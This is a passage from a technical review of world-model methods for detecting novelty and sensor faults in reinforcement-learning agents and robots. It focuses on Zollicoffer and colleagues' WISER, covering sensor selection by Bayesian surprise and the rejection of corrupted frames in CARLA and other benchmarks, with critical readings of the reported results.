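Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in normal environments, then introduced one novelty at a time and recorded 300 episodes for each, without retraining. They compared their rule with RIQN and with PP-MARE, which measures the difference between an image decoded from the prior and one decoded from the posterior. Both baselines needed thresholds, which the researchers tuned for the environments.

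The KL rule's false positive rate was at most 0.01 in every environment. RIQN's rate averaged 0.275 on DeepMind Control and 0.308 on Atari, and it reached 0.52 in MiniGrid. PP-MARE's rate was nearly as low as the KL rule's, so the KL rule's advantage over RIQN seems to come partly from using the world model at all. Even 0.01 may be too high for a car, because if it is a rate per step, it allows one false alarm every 100 steps.

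The table shows a selection of the results, with delays in steps.

| Novelty | KL rule: delay | KL rule: AUROC | RIQN: delay | RIQN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent teleports | ≤ 0.01 | 0.992 | 6.29 | 0.950 |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.11 | 0.732 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.760 |
| Freeway: cars turn invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
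| Seaquest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 0.949 | 157.3 | 0.390 |
| Humanoid: strong image noise | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.982 |
| Walker: mild image noise | 17.6 | 0.573 | 2.73 | 0.883 |
| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.20 | 0.915 |
| Cartpole: strong joint damping | 25.0 | 0.770 | 1.66 | 0.520 |
| Quadruped: strong joint damping | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

The KL rule detected obvious changes almost immediately but was much slower when the change was physical and subtle. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it took about 50 steps to detect a heavier pole. On the four-legged Quadruped, its AUROC for extra joint damping was 0.512 for the milder setting and 0.507 for the stronger one, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. RIQN and PP-MARE scored below 0.5 on both settings.

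RIQN's short detection delays on Cartpole may be misleading, because its false positive rate there was as high as 68%. At that rate, an alarm would usually come within a step or two even if nothing had changed. This probably explains how RIQN flagged the damping in 1.66 steps with an AUROC of only 0.520. Its advantage on mild noise looks more genuine. On Cartpole its AUROC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.853 for the KL rule, and the gap on Walker was wider still. A car might meet this kind of sensor fault every day, so the KL rule's weakness here matters in practice.

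The rule ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on DeepMind Control, because RIQN predicts and monitors every feature of the observation separately. The rule is less reliable in the first few steps of an episode, when its memory is nearly empty and surprise is high even in normal conditions.

The rule also depends on the type of world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted it to IRIS, a transformer-based model, and tested it on three changes to the cars in the Atari game Freeway. Delays rose from at most 0.01 steps to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps. Diffusion models that generate images directly have no latent prior and posterior, so they cannot use the rule.

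Policy entropy, which measures how undecided the agent is between actions, was only weakly related to surprise in these experiments, whether or not the rule had flagged a novelty. An agent can apparently remain decisive when its model no longer predicts the world, so policy entropy may be a poor warning sign even if it seems simpler than surprise.

### When the agent, and not the world, is the reason for surprise

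An alarm can also reflect a real error in the model's predictions without being caused by a change in the environment. In MiniGrid, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal so that reaching it did nothing, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came when the agent interacted with this fake goal. Accuracy was 0.49 for the KL rule, 0.46 for PP-MARE and 0.21 for RIQN.

The KL rule often flagged the view of an open door from its far side, even though the door had not changed. The agent had learned to go through the door to the goal and had no reason to turn round, so its world model had trained on few examples of that view. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

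The improvement came from filling a known gap, and a developer can't fill every gap in advance. It also raises doubt about the low false positive rates, because Zollicoffer and colleagues measured them while a trained policy followed its usual routes. A car's detour through unfamiliar but ordinary streets could produce many more false alarms.

### Calibrated monitors on robots

Robot monitors published in 2026 mostly rely on conformal calibration. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot that reads gauges. They trained one world model on videos of successful readings and another on videos of known failures, such as a blocked view. A video counts as unfamiliar if both models' latent prediction errors exceed their thresholds. The unfamiliar test videos showed glare, shadows and blur.

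With each threshold set at the 90th percentile of its calibration scores, the monitor correctly classified about 91% of the successes, 92% of the known failures and 91% of the unfamiliar videos. At the 95th percentile, it recognised only 77% of the unfamiliar videos, and at the maximum it recognised none. Accuracy on successes also fell, because the monitor recognises a success partly by its high error under the failure model. The 90th percentile was the best choice on these same test results, so its accuracy may be slightly optimistic. Ho and colleagues also ran the monitor with a real Spot robot, where each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of the connection to a remote server.

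Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. The usual failure was a dropped cable. Their world model has only about 570,000 trainable parameters because it works on the codes of a pretrained video encoder. It learned from 83 successful runs and predicts the next code and a standard deviation for each of the code's components.

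The monitor averages these standard deviations into one uncertainty score per step and smooths the score over 50 steps, with more weight on recent ones. It takes the maximum smoothed score in the run and compares it with the 85% quantile of the maximums from normal runs. Ward and colleagues had 14 further normal runs and nine failures. They randomly split the normal runs into halves, one for calibration and one for testing, and averaged the results over 32 splits.

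| Score | Normal runs accepted | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Latent prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Density model (logpZO) | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |

Predicted uncertainty detected more failures than prediction error did. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even when the situation is unfamiliar. Predicted uncertainty can also be computed without the next frame, and in one example it rose sharply before the cable fell. But in the same example it also tended to rise during harmless grasp attempts, which were rare in the training data.

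The false alarm rate of about 12% is close to the intended 15%, but there were only seven normal test runs, so a single run changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The acceptance rate also had a standard deviation of 17 points across splits. Ward and colleagues say that their method violates the formal assumption of exchangeability, and that harmless changes such as a new background colour could trigger an alarm.

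A constant threshold is a poor fit for long tasks, in which some stages are normally harder to predict than others. *Foresight*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), lets the threshold vary over time. Its score is not surprise in the strict sense, since it never compares a prediction with what followed:

1. A world model encodes recent frames and predicts the latent states that should follow from the robot's next planned actions.
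2. A small transformer reads the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. It learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures.
3. For every time step, the average score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $\sigma_t$ come from successful calibration runs.
4. Each of those runs receives one number, its largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$. The $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these numbers is $\hat q$.
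5. The robot raises an alarm when $s_t \ge \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$.

A high surprise score during a difficult grasp does not raise an alarm if successful runs also scored high at that point. This method probably works best when runs proceed at a similar pace, because a slow run would be compared with the threshold for a later stage.

Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with four earlier types of monitor on simulated tasks, including an adapted version of Ho and colleagues' method.

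| Benchmark | Average steps | Foresight: AUROC | Foresight: balanced accuracy | Ho and colleagues' method: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Foresight had the best balanced accuracy on all three benchmarks, but it was trained on both successes and failures, while the adapted method was trained only on successes. Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each method and benchmark to maximise balanced accuracy across the cross-validation folds, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods. AUROC does not depend on that choice, and on LIBERO-Long another monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than Foresight (0.91).

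The chosen $\alpha$ was 0.02 on LIBERO-Long and ManiSkill-Long, but the calibration sets seem too small to guarantee a 2% false alarm rate. That guarantee requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, and the data splits and success rates imply only about 25 for LIBERO-Long and 10 for ManiSkill-Long. The thresholds may still work well without the guarantee.

On real robot arms, Foresight's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four policies. Results were less consistent when the monitor was trained on a different policy from the one it was monitoring. A monitor trained on runs of the policy π0.5 scored 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT scored only 0.56 on π0.5. This may be because π0.5 sometimes misses an object and then goes back for it, and a monitor trained without examples of such recoveries may classify the miss as the start of a failure. Foresight also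 takes about 183 milliseconds to extract its features on a data-centre GPU, which may be too slow for agile tasks.

A monitor that uses planned actions can in principle raise the alarm before anything has gone wrong. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAIA* on a real robot arm, with tasks such as inserting, pressing and wiping, in which a part can jam with little visible warning. Their world model predicts images and contact forces for the next 50 steps. A second network, trained on frames that people labelled as normal or anomalous, estimates whether an anomaly is coming. On familiar tasks, the median warning came 28 steps before the anomaly, or about 0.9 seconds, with a balanced accuracy of 0.765. On five new tasks, after adaptation with 10 training runs each, the figures were 25 steps and 0.710.

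## Choosing which sensors to trust

An alarm is only useful if the agent can respond to it. When glare blinds the front camera of a car that also has lidar and a map, the best response may be to ignore the camera and drive using the lidar and map. To do that, the agent has to work out which sensor is at fault.

Engineers call this fault detection, isolation and recovery, and they usually do it with duplicate sensors. If two wheel sensors report 50 km/h and a third reports 80, the third is probably broken. The multi-sensor half of WISER instead compares each sensor's reading with the world model's prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't assume that an agent has duplicate sensors, because one disturbance would probably affect all the copies, as a low sun would affect two cameras facing it. WISER's "sensors" can also be several representations of one camera's output, such as the raw image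 and a map of the objects in it.

*Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a model for robot manipulation that detects a corrupted sensor by its reconstruction error, discards it and compensates with the remaining sensors. WISER applies similar steps to agents with a world model and uses Bayesian surprise to find the fault.

### Training with missing sensors

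To ignore a camera, the agent replaces its image with a blank one. If the world model trained with every sensor present, a blank image is itself unfamiliar and raises surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore train the model with sensor dropout. With $n$ sensors, they do the following at every time step of the stored experience:

1. Draw a number $u$ from 0 to $n-1$, with every value equally likely.
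2. Put the sensors in random order.
3. Blank the first $u$ sensors and train the world model on the result.

At least one sensor always remains. With seven sensors, each one is missing about 43% of the time, and one step in seven has only two sensors left. The model therefore often trains on small sets of sensors.

Training includes far fewer long absences than short ones. A new random draw at each step decides which sensors are blank, so the chance that a given sensor stays blank for ten steps in a row is about 0.02%. During training, the memory $h$ has therefore nearly always received a recent image from every sensor, whereas a dirty lens might make a camera useless for a whole journey.

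Sensor dropout goes back at least to *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017). In that study, policies trained with dropout performed slightly worse at the end of training than policies trained without it, but the policies without it performed poorly when some of their sensors failed. Zollicoffer and colleagues found no such drop in final performance on six tasks. Their agents learned more slowly at first, then reached similar or slightly higher scores with less variation.

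Dropout teaches an agent to act without some of its sensors, but not to recognise which ones to ignore. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) present the Robust Multimodal Encoder (RME), which combines whichever sensors are present. They acknowledge that they assume the agent already knows which sensors have failed.

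Given that knowledge, RME works well. On Cassie, a real two-legged robot, an ordinary policy that received zeros from a failed shin sensor fell over, while the RME policy kept walking even when all four tested joint sensors failed. There were only two trials per condition. In simulated manipulation tasks, RME retained about 70–80% of its normal performance with a single camera image and the robot's own joint readings.

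### How WISER selects sensors

WISER adds the missing step. At every time step after training, the agent does the following:

1. For each sensor in turn, blank all the others, encode the result together with the memory $h_t$, and compute the surprise. Sample a code from the posterior.
2. Sort the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Return to the full observation and blank the most surprising sensor. Compute the surprise and sample a code, then blank the next sensor as well, and continue down the list.
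4. Keep the code with the lowest surprise from steps 1 and 3, and let the policy act on it.

The prior depends only on the memory, so it is the same for every candidate. The example below uses invented numbers for a car with four sensors. In the glare column, the memory correctly indicates a red light. In the other column, the light has just turned red, but the memory still indicates green.

| Sensors in use | Surprise with glare on the camera | Surprise when the light turns red |
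|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 2.38 | 1.76 |
| Traffic-signal map only | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Lidar only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Route map only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All except the most surprising | **0.10** | 1.70 |
| The two least surprising | 0.20 | **0.25** |
| The least surprising | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When there is glare, the agent drops the camera and keeps the other three sensors, as a designer would want. When the traffic light turns red, it keeps the lidar and the route map but drops the camera and the signal map, the only sensors that show the light, even though both work and agree with each other.

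With seven sensors, steps 1 and 3 take seven model evaluations each, for a total of 14. An exhaustive search would take 127, one for every non-empty subset. Zollicoffer and colleagues give their algorithm's complexity as $O(n \log n)$, but this covers only the sorting, which takes almost no time for seven numbers. Most of the time goes to running the model, which the algorithm does $2n$ times. With 20 sensors, it needs 40 evaluations, compared with about a million for an exhaustive search, but with three sensors it needs six compared with seven. An ordinary DreamerV3 agent needs only one evaluation per time step.

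As printed, the algorithm never scores the full observation, because step 3 blanks a sensor before the first evaluation. The agent would therefore discard at least one sensor even when all of them work. The formula behind the algorithm allows the full set, and the paper describes selection as a response to abnormally high surprise, so the omission may just be a mistake in the pseudocode.

The last round of step 3 blanks the one remaining sensor and scores an empty observation. Dropout training never includes an empty observation, so the encoder's output could be almost anything. If the empty observation had the lowest surprise, the agent would act without any sensor input. Setting the algorithm's optional limit on blanked sensors to $n-1$ would prevent this.

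### Driving with up to five failed sensors

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on three tasks: handling a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Their supplement lists seven sensors: a lidar, a forward-facing camera, a collision detector and four bird's-eye maps that the simulator draws. The maps show roads and vehicles, traffic signals, the route, or all of these at once.

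The experiments corrupted between zero and five sensors with pixel noise, glare, jumps in brightness or contrast, or lag. Each agent ran for 15,000 simulation steps in each of the 72 combinations of task, corruption type and number of corrupted sensors. The agent's actions affected what it saw next, and it received no information about the faults.

| Agent | Training | Selects sensors | Result as more sensors failed |
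|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary DreamerV3 | No | Steepest decline, often to near zero or below |
| Augmented | Images with Gaussian noise | No | More stable under moderate Gaussian noise, but clearly worse with many failures |
| RME | Random masking | No | Less variable, but still sensitive to glare and lag |
| WISER | Sensor dropout | Yes | Mild decline and the highest scores overall |

WISER's advantage was clearest under glare and jumps in brightness or contrast. Under Gaussian noise, it performed about as well as the augmented agent, which had trained on that noise. Lag reduced every agent's score. A delayed frame is a normal image of a slightly earlier moment, so it may not look very different from what the model expects. Zollicoffer and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of scores, so the exact size of WISER's lead is hard to determine.

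The comparison also doesn't show how much of the lead comes from selection, because WISER differs from the base agent in both its training and its selection of sensors. RME is the closest thing to an agent with dropout and no selection, but Peri and colleagues designed it for known failures. Here it received corrupted images with no indication of which ones to ignore.

The comparison would be more informative with two more agents. One would use WISER's dropout training but always keep every sensor, to isolate the benefit of selecting sensors. The other would be given a list of the failed sensors, to show how close WISER comes to perfect detection. Outside researchers could run both tests on the right-turn task, because GeighZ's repository *WISER* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains one agent trained with dropout and one trained without it.

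### Scores and safety costs in Safety Gymnasium

The Safety Gymnasium tests used three cameras with overlapping views: one from above, one from the front of the vehicle and one from the dashboard. In two tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the third, the robot had to press buttons. The corruptions were pixel noise, glare, jumps in brightness or contrast, and blocked regions of the image.

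WISER had the most robust scores. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured safety by dividing the score by the task's penalty for violations such as collisions. They call WISER's ratio "competitive" in the main paper and report consistent improvements on all three tasks in the supplement.

This ratio is an awkward measure of safety because an agent with a score of 30 and a cost of 10 has the same ratio as one with a score of 3 and a cost of 1. When the score is negative, a higher cost makes the ratio look better. At a score of −10, raising the cost from 10 to 100 moves the ratio from −1 to −0.1. The results support the claim that WISER gets more done for each unit of safety cost, but they don't show that it causes less harm in total.

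### Agreement with exhaustive search

Zollicoffer and colleagues also ran the exhaustive search on the three CARLA tasks and compared it with their faster algorithm at several levels of corruption. The two methods usually had similar scores. Both performed well under glare and got steadily worse as lag increased. With pixel noise and brightness changes, the trends were uneven, and scores dropped sharply on the four-lane road at one of the higher intensities.

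The faster algorithm could have done much worse, because it tries only one set of each size between two and six sensors. For example, there are 35 ways to choose three sensors out of seven, but it tries only the set made up of the three sensors that were least surprising on their own. If two sensors looked normal separately but contradicted each other, the algorithm might never try the best set. The results suggest that this seldom mattered in these tests.

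Both searches look for the set of sensors with the least surprise, so their agreement shows that the shortcut finds nearly as good a solution to that problem. It can't show that the least surprising sensors are the most useful, so the comparison doesn't establish Zollicoffer and colleagues' conclusion that the surprise signal reliably ranks sensors by usefulness.

### Why the least surprising sensor may be the least useful

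There is a mathematical reason to doubt that they are. If the posterior follows Bayes' rule exactly and the sensors work normally, then for a given memory $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)\,\big]\Big] = I(z;x\mid h).$$

The right side is the mutual information, which measures how much the observation $x$ reveals about the code $z$ on average. So the average surprise from a working sensor equals the information it provides.

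In the traffic light example, the prior is 0.9 for "green" and 0.1 for "red". A perfect camera produces about 0.11 nats of surprise when the light is green and 2.30 nats when it is red, for an average of 0.33. A camera pointed at the sky reveals nothing about the light and always produces zero surprise, so an agent that minimised surprise would always choose it.

Adding a sensor can't reduce the average information, so an ideal model would also tend to favour small sets. The empty observation would have zero surprise, and no set of sensors could have less. Real encoders are imperfect, which probably helps WISER here. In the glare column of the earlier table, three sensors score better than one only because the example assumes that the encoder makes larger errors when it has less input.

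Dropout training solves a different problem, which is how to handle missing inputs. The paper *Knockout* describes an ideal solution called marginalisation, in which a model averages over everything the missing input might have contained. This gives well-calibrated predictions but takes too much computation to do directly for images. If dropout training taught the encoder to approximate marginalisation, the estimate of the light's colour would fall back to the prior when the camera was blank. The prior is the best available estimate in that case, and also the least surprising.

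Dropout training makes losing a sensor safer, but it also removes much of the surprise that a missing sensor would otherwise cause. That surprise was the main thing discouraging the agent from throwing away good information. The selection step doesn't measure whether the remaining sensors are enough for the task.

The problem can also persist after the agent drops the camera that shows the red light. The code "green" enters the agent's memory, so the next prior may still favour green. The camera then looks surprising again, and the agent keeps dropping it. If the model has learned how long lights usually stay green, its prior will eventually shift toward red and the agent will accept the camera, but the car may have entered the junction by then. A memory that is already wrong causes the same problem, because a clean sensor that contradicts it looks faulty.

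WISER's good scores in CARLA show that this did not ruin its driving there. One possible reason is that the full bird's-eye map contains nearly everything the other maps show, so an agent could discard several sensors and lose little. The tasks may also not have required much sensory information. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* measured how much performance robots lost when they received no observations for varying lengths of time, and found that sensory information was "surprisingly rarely task-critical" in many common tasks. How much it mattered depended largely on the task, and especially on whether the dynamics were random. A better test of WISER would combine a clean but uninformative sensor with an event that the agent can't predict and has to react to, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

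The amount of information a sensor provides does not always justify including or excluding it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Masked Imitation Learning* that some sensors are useless for decisions and can prevent a policy from working in new environments. They therefore try to identify the inputs that remain valid across environments. This goal is closer to what a driver needs than minimizing surprise on the current frame.

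A simple change to WISER might be to keep the largest set of sensors whose surprise is within its normal range. Occasional red lights would fall within that range if the calibration data included enough of them. But this change would bring back the threshold that WISER's selection step avoids, and the problems of setting it. Another option is to use agreement between sensors, as traditional fault detection does. If the camera and the signal map independently indicate a red light, a real change is more likely than two matching faults, but WISER doesn't take that agreement into account.

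### When a cow behaves like a zombie

Zollicoffer and colleagues also ran a small test in which the world changed and the sensors kept working. They used the survival game Crafter and gave the agent six representations of it: a colour view, a greyscale view, a map of objects, a map of dangers, a record of the agent's health at each place, and a grid of nearby objects. They then introduced three changes:

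- A yellow blob attacked the agent but looked harmless on the danger map.
- Some cows behaved like zombies.
- All the grass turned bright yellow.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the base agent with two versions of WISER, one that used only the least surprising representation and one that used the full procedure. Selection improved the scores. The full procedure seemed to help more with the yellow grass, which mainly affected the colour image, while a single representation seemed more useful for the enemies, which affected several representations. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and say that the experiment is outside the main scope of their work.

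Ignoring evidence of a dangerous cow seems at first an odd way to help the agent. The paper's explanation is that the policy has never learned how to respond to one, so the evidence only makes the latent state unfamiliar and the agent's behaviour unpredictable. This is a reasonable defence of WISER for real novelties, but it doesn't apply to a red light, which may be surprising at that moment but which the policy knows how to handle.

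The tests also guaranteed that at least one sensor would stay clean. Heavy fog or a power fault could affect all of a car's sensors at once, and the selection step would still return the least surprising set, however bad it was. The agent would then need to reject the whole observation and continue from its prediction, which WISER's single-sensor method is meant to do.

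## Rejecting a bad observation and relying on prediction

If glare whitens a frame from a car's only camera, the car can ignore that frame and act on what its world model predicted. WISER's single-sensor method does this and also tries to clean up frames that are only slightly damaged. Zollicoffer and colleagues want the agent to keep following its current objective, such as staying in lane or stopping at a sign, while its view is corrupted.

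### Accept, clean or reject

The agent first scores how badly damaged the frame is. The score, $M(x)$, is the reconstruction error with an empty memory, which is the average difference between the frame and the model's decoded version of it. The threshold $\tau$ lies five standard deviations above the average error in the normal environment, so setting it requires no examples of faults. For each new frame, the agent does the following:

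1. Compute $M(x)$. If it is below $\tau$, accept the frame as clean.
2. Otherwise, encode the frame together with the current memory $h_t$ and decode the result. The decoded image, $D(x)$, serves as a cleaned version.
3. Compute $M(D(x))$. If it is below $\tau$, accept the cleaned image in place of the original.
4. Otherwise, reject the frame. Sample the code $z_t$ from the prior instead of the posterior, and let the policy act on it.

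Zollicoffer and colleagues describe this as a machine with two states. The agent is in ground-truth mode while it accepts frames and in predictive mode while it rejects them. It keeps its memory when it enters predictive mode. When it accepts a frame again, it performs a "context reset", which realigns the memory with the frame.

In the example below, the car is braking for a red light. The numbers are invented. The normal error averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the threshold is 0.040.

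| Frame | Error | Error after cleaning | Decision | Source of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear, red light | 0.021 | – | Accept | The frame |
| 2. Light haze | 0.052 | 0.031 | Accept the cleaned image | The cleaned image |
| 3. Glare | 0.240 | 0.090 | Reject, enter predictive mode | The prior |
| 4. Glare | 0.260 | 0.095 | Reject | The prior |
| 5. Clear, green light | 0.022 | – | Accept, realign the memory | The frame |

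At frame 3, the agent updates its memory as usual. The prior still favours "red", so the car keeps braking, whereas an ordinary DreamerV3 agent might have read the glare as "green" and released the brake. At frame 4, the memory update uses the predicted code from frame 3, so the agent is basing one prediction on another.

The light turned green during the glare, so frame 5 contradicts the memory and its Bayesian surprise would be large. The agent still accepts the frame, because the reconstruction error does not depend on the memory and green lights are familiar. This avoids the main weakness of WISER's multi-sensor method, which can discard a working camera because the light has changed. Drift in the memory also cannot keep the agent in predictive mode, as it could if the score were Bayesian surprise.

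The first check would never detect a frozen camera that keeps sending the same normal picture. Zollicoffer and colleagues included lag in their multi-sensor tests but not in their single-sensor ones.

The second check may also be weaker than it looks. The cleaned image comes from the model's own decoder, which has learned to draw ordinary roads, so the model will probably reconstruct the image well even if it doesn't match the real road. The check could therefore miss errors like the perceptual hallucinations Hansen and Wang describe, in which a model redraws an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one.

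How often the agent rejects good frames depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors followed a bell curve, a good frame from a camera taking 20 frames a second would fail the first check about once every two days. Without that assumption, the failure rate is only guaranteed to be at most 3.8%, or up to one good frame every 1.3 seconds. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report the rate they observed.

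They also describe the context reset only in words, and its effect depends on whether the agent clears its memory. Clearing it removes the drift but also loses the car's speed, which a single frame doesn't show. If the agent keeps its memory and encodes the new frame with it, some of the drift carries over into the new latent state.

### Four-lane driving with one camera

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on CARLA's four-lane road in 192 settings that differed in the type and intensity of corruption and the proportion of frames affected. They compared it with an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, median filtering and Hybrid RSSM. Median filtering smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and Hybrid RSSM learns to leave distractors out of its latent state.

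The agent that used rejection scored highest under every type of corruption. The other agents' scores fell further below zero as the noise increased, but its scores did not. Results on the right-turn and stop-sign tasks were similar. The paper plots the scores as three-dimensional surfaces and gives no table, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

None of the three alternatives can reject a frame. Median filtering can remove isolated specks, but when glare whitens a whole neighbourhood of pixels, the median is white too. Hybrid RSSM was built for scenes in which the task remains visible. The results are therefore good evidence that being able to reject a frame helps, but weaker evidence that WISER's way of doing it is the best one. A useful baseline would be an agent that reuses the last accepted frame until a new one passes the check.

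Raising the proportion of corrupted frames harmed every method more than raising the intensity of the corruption did. We would expect this of the rejection method in particular. Once the agent has rejected a frame, the severity of the corruption no longer matters, but the agent still has to wait for a clean frame.

The length of that wait depends on how the corrupted frames are arranged, which the paper doesn't specify. If they are scattered at random and make up 75% of the total, a run of them lasts four frames on average, and only about 1% of runs last longer than 15. At 87.5%, the average is eight frames, and about 13% of runs last longer than 15. Ten seconds of continuous glare at 20 frames a second would blind the car for 200 frames, so good scores with scattered corruption wouldn't show that the agent can cope with glare that long.

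### Other scores and other ways to clean a frame

In the supplement to the paper, Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error with either Bayesian surprise or a score from ResNet-18, an image classifier they trained on 200,000 observations with and without Gaussian pixel noise. The table gives average scores on the four-lane task with 75% and 87.5% of frames corrupted.

| Corruption | Classifier, 75% | Surprise, 75% | Classifier, 87.5% | Surprise, 87.5% |
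|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 571.9 | 241.7 | 391.2 | 164.1 |
| Blocked regions | 483.5 | 275.6 | 228.6 | 257.5 |
| Colour fringing | −188.4 | 105.5 | −439.1 | −18.1 |
| Glare | −578.1 | 100.4 | −717.2 | 55.1 |
| Brightness or contrast jumps | −466.1 | 71.7 | −1,237.0 | 39.2 |

The classifier scored more than twice as high as surprise detection on the noise it was trained on, and it also did better on blocked regions at the lower proportion. It failed badly on glare, colour fringing and brightness jumps, presumably because it had not been trained on them and so let the damaged frames through.

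Surprise detection never scored very well or very badly. Averaged over the five corruptions, it scored 159 at the lower proportion and 100 at the higher one, while the classifier scored −35 and −355. Training a detector for a specific fault is probably better when a developer knows which fault to expect, and surprise detection is safer for unexpected faults. The scores also varied a lot. Under Gaussian noise, the standard deviation for surprise detection was 287.7, larger than the average.

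The table doesn't include the reconstruction error that the main experiments used, so the ablation doesn't establish whether that score beats both alternatives.

A separate test kept the original score and changed the cleaning step. One version blended the current frame with the frame the world model predicted, and another used Restormer, an off-the-shelf network for restoring damaged images. Blending scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, and its advantage was largest under glare (466.4 against 308.8 at the lower of two intensities, and 448.2 against 256.6 at the higher). This is probably because glare erases most of the detail a restoration network needs, while the world model can fill in the scene from earlier frames. But blending can also fade real objects, such as a pedestrian on a road the model predicted would be empty.

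### The Cosmos video test

The same procedure works with a model that has no latent prior or posterior. Zollicoffer and colleagues applied it to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a diffusion model that generates video by gradually removing noise from images. Cosmos continues a video from its last few frames, so damage to those frames spreads into everything it generates. In this test, the rejection score was the squared error between a frame and the model's prediction of it. To clean a frame, the method added noise to its encoded version and then used the model to remove the noise.

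The input was a video of a robot arm pouring liquid, with 75% of it corrupted. Rejection raised the average score on a benchmark that combines eight measures of video quality from 0.755 to 0.810. Without rejection, jumps in brightness and contrast lowered the score the most, to 0.719, and rejection raised it to 0.812. Blocked regions lowered it the least, to 0.787, and rejection raised it to 0.810.

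The paper also reports relative gains, but some don't match the average scores, so the absolute scores are the better guide. For colour fringing, a rise from 0.774 to 0.808 is a gain of 4.4%, but the paper reports 3.13%.

With rejection, the scores for all five corruptions were within 0.004 of one another, however much damage each had done without it. That suggests the method removed most of the influence of the bad frames. However, there is no score for the uncorrupted video, so it isn't clear how much of the lost quality the method recovered. The benchmark measures qualities such as sharpness, smooth motion and a consistent background, and no robot acted on the generated frames. A video could score well on most of these measures and still show the arm pouring at the wrong moment, so this test provides little evidence about safety.

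### When the strange frame shows a real hazard

The most serious objection to rejecting strange frames is that the agent may need to see what makes them strange. WISER's check may reject a frame showing an overturned lorry, for example, even though a red light is familiar enough to pass.

Suppose the model reconstructs the lorry's pixels with an average error of 0.3 and the rest of the scene with the usual 0.020. While the lorry is far away and covers 5% of the image, the frame's average error is 0.034, below the threshold of 0.040. When the lorry is close enough to cover 20%, the error is 0.076, so the frame fails the first check. As the lorry gets closer, the agent therefore becomes more likely to discard the original frame and rely on either a cleaned image, in which the decoder may have replaced the lorry with road, or a prediction that may not include the lorry.

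Prediction also can't reveal an event that begins after the agent stops observing. In *CyberWorld* (2026), a world model of a simulated computer network under attack received observations for four steps and then had to predict the rest. It could keep predicting that a machine was quiet after the machine had started to raise alerts, and its predicted reward often stayed near zero when penalties occurred.

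Zollicoffer and colleagues reply, much as they did about the dangerous cows in Crafter, that the frame wouldn't help a policy never trained on such a scene. With a stable latent state, the agent can at least carry out a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over. They tested this by prescribing a response for a situation like an accident or a blocked road.

| Condition | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
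| No response | 72.17 ± 46.32 | 100% |
| Prescribed response without WISER | 266.07 ± 270.85 | 63.29% |
| Prescribed response with WISER | 390.19 ± 134.43 | 7.69% |

The large difference between 63.29% and 7.69% supports the claim that an order to pull over isn't enough if the strange scene corrupts the state that the policy uses to steer. The agent carried out the order much better when it kept the scene out of that state.

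But the test leaves out the hardest part, deciding that the car should pull over, because the researchers supplied that decision. Every run without a response failed. A real car would need a separate component, such as a safety filter, to notice the hazard and choose the manoeuvre. WISER could help because the agent can pass on a warning when it rejects a frame, while still keeping that frame out of its latent state. A harmless burst of glare would trigger the same warning, though, so the car might pull over often.

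The supplement doesn't give the number of runs or define what counted as a failure. One failure in 13 runs would give a rate of 7.69%, so the sample may have been small. The supplement also describes only one illustrative scenario. Pulling over is safe only if the space beside the road is free, and an agent that is ignoring its camera can't check that.

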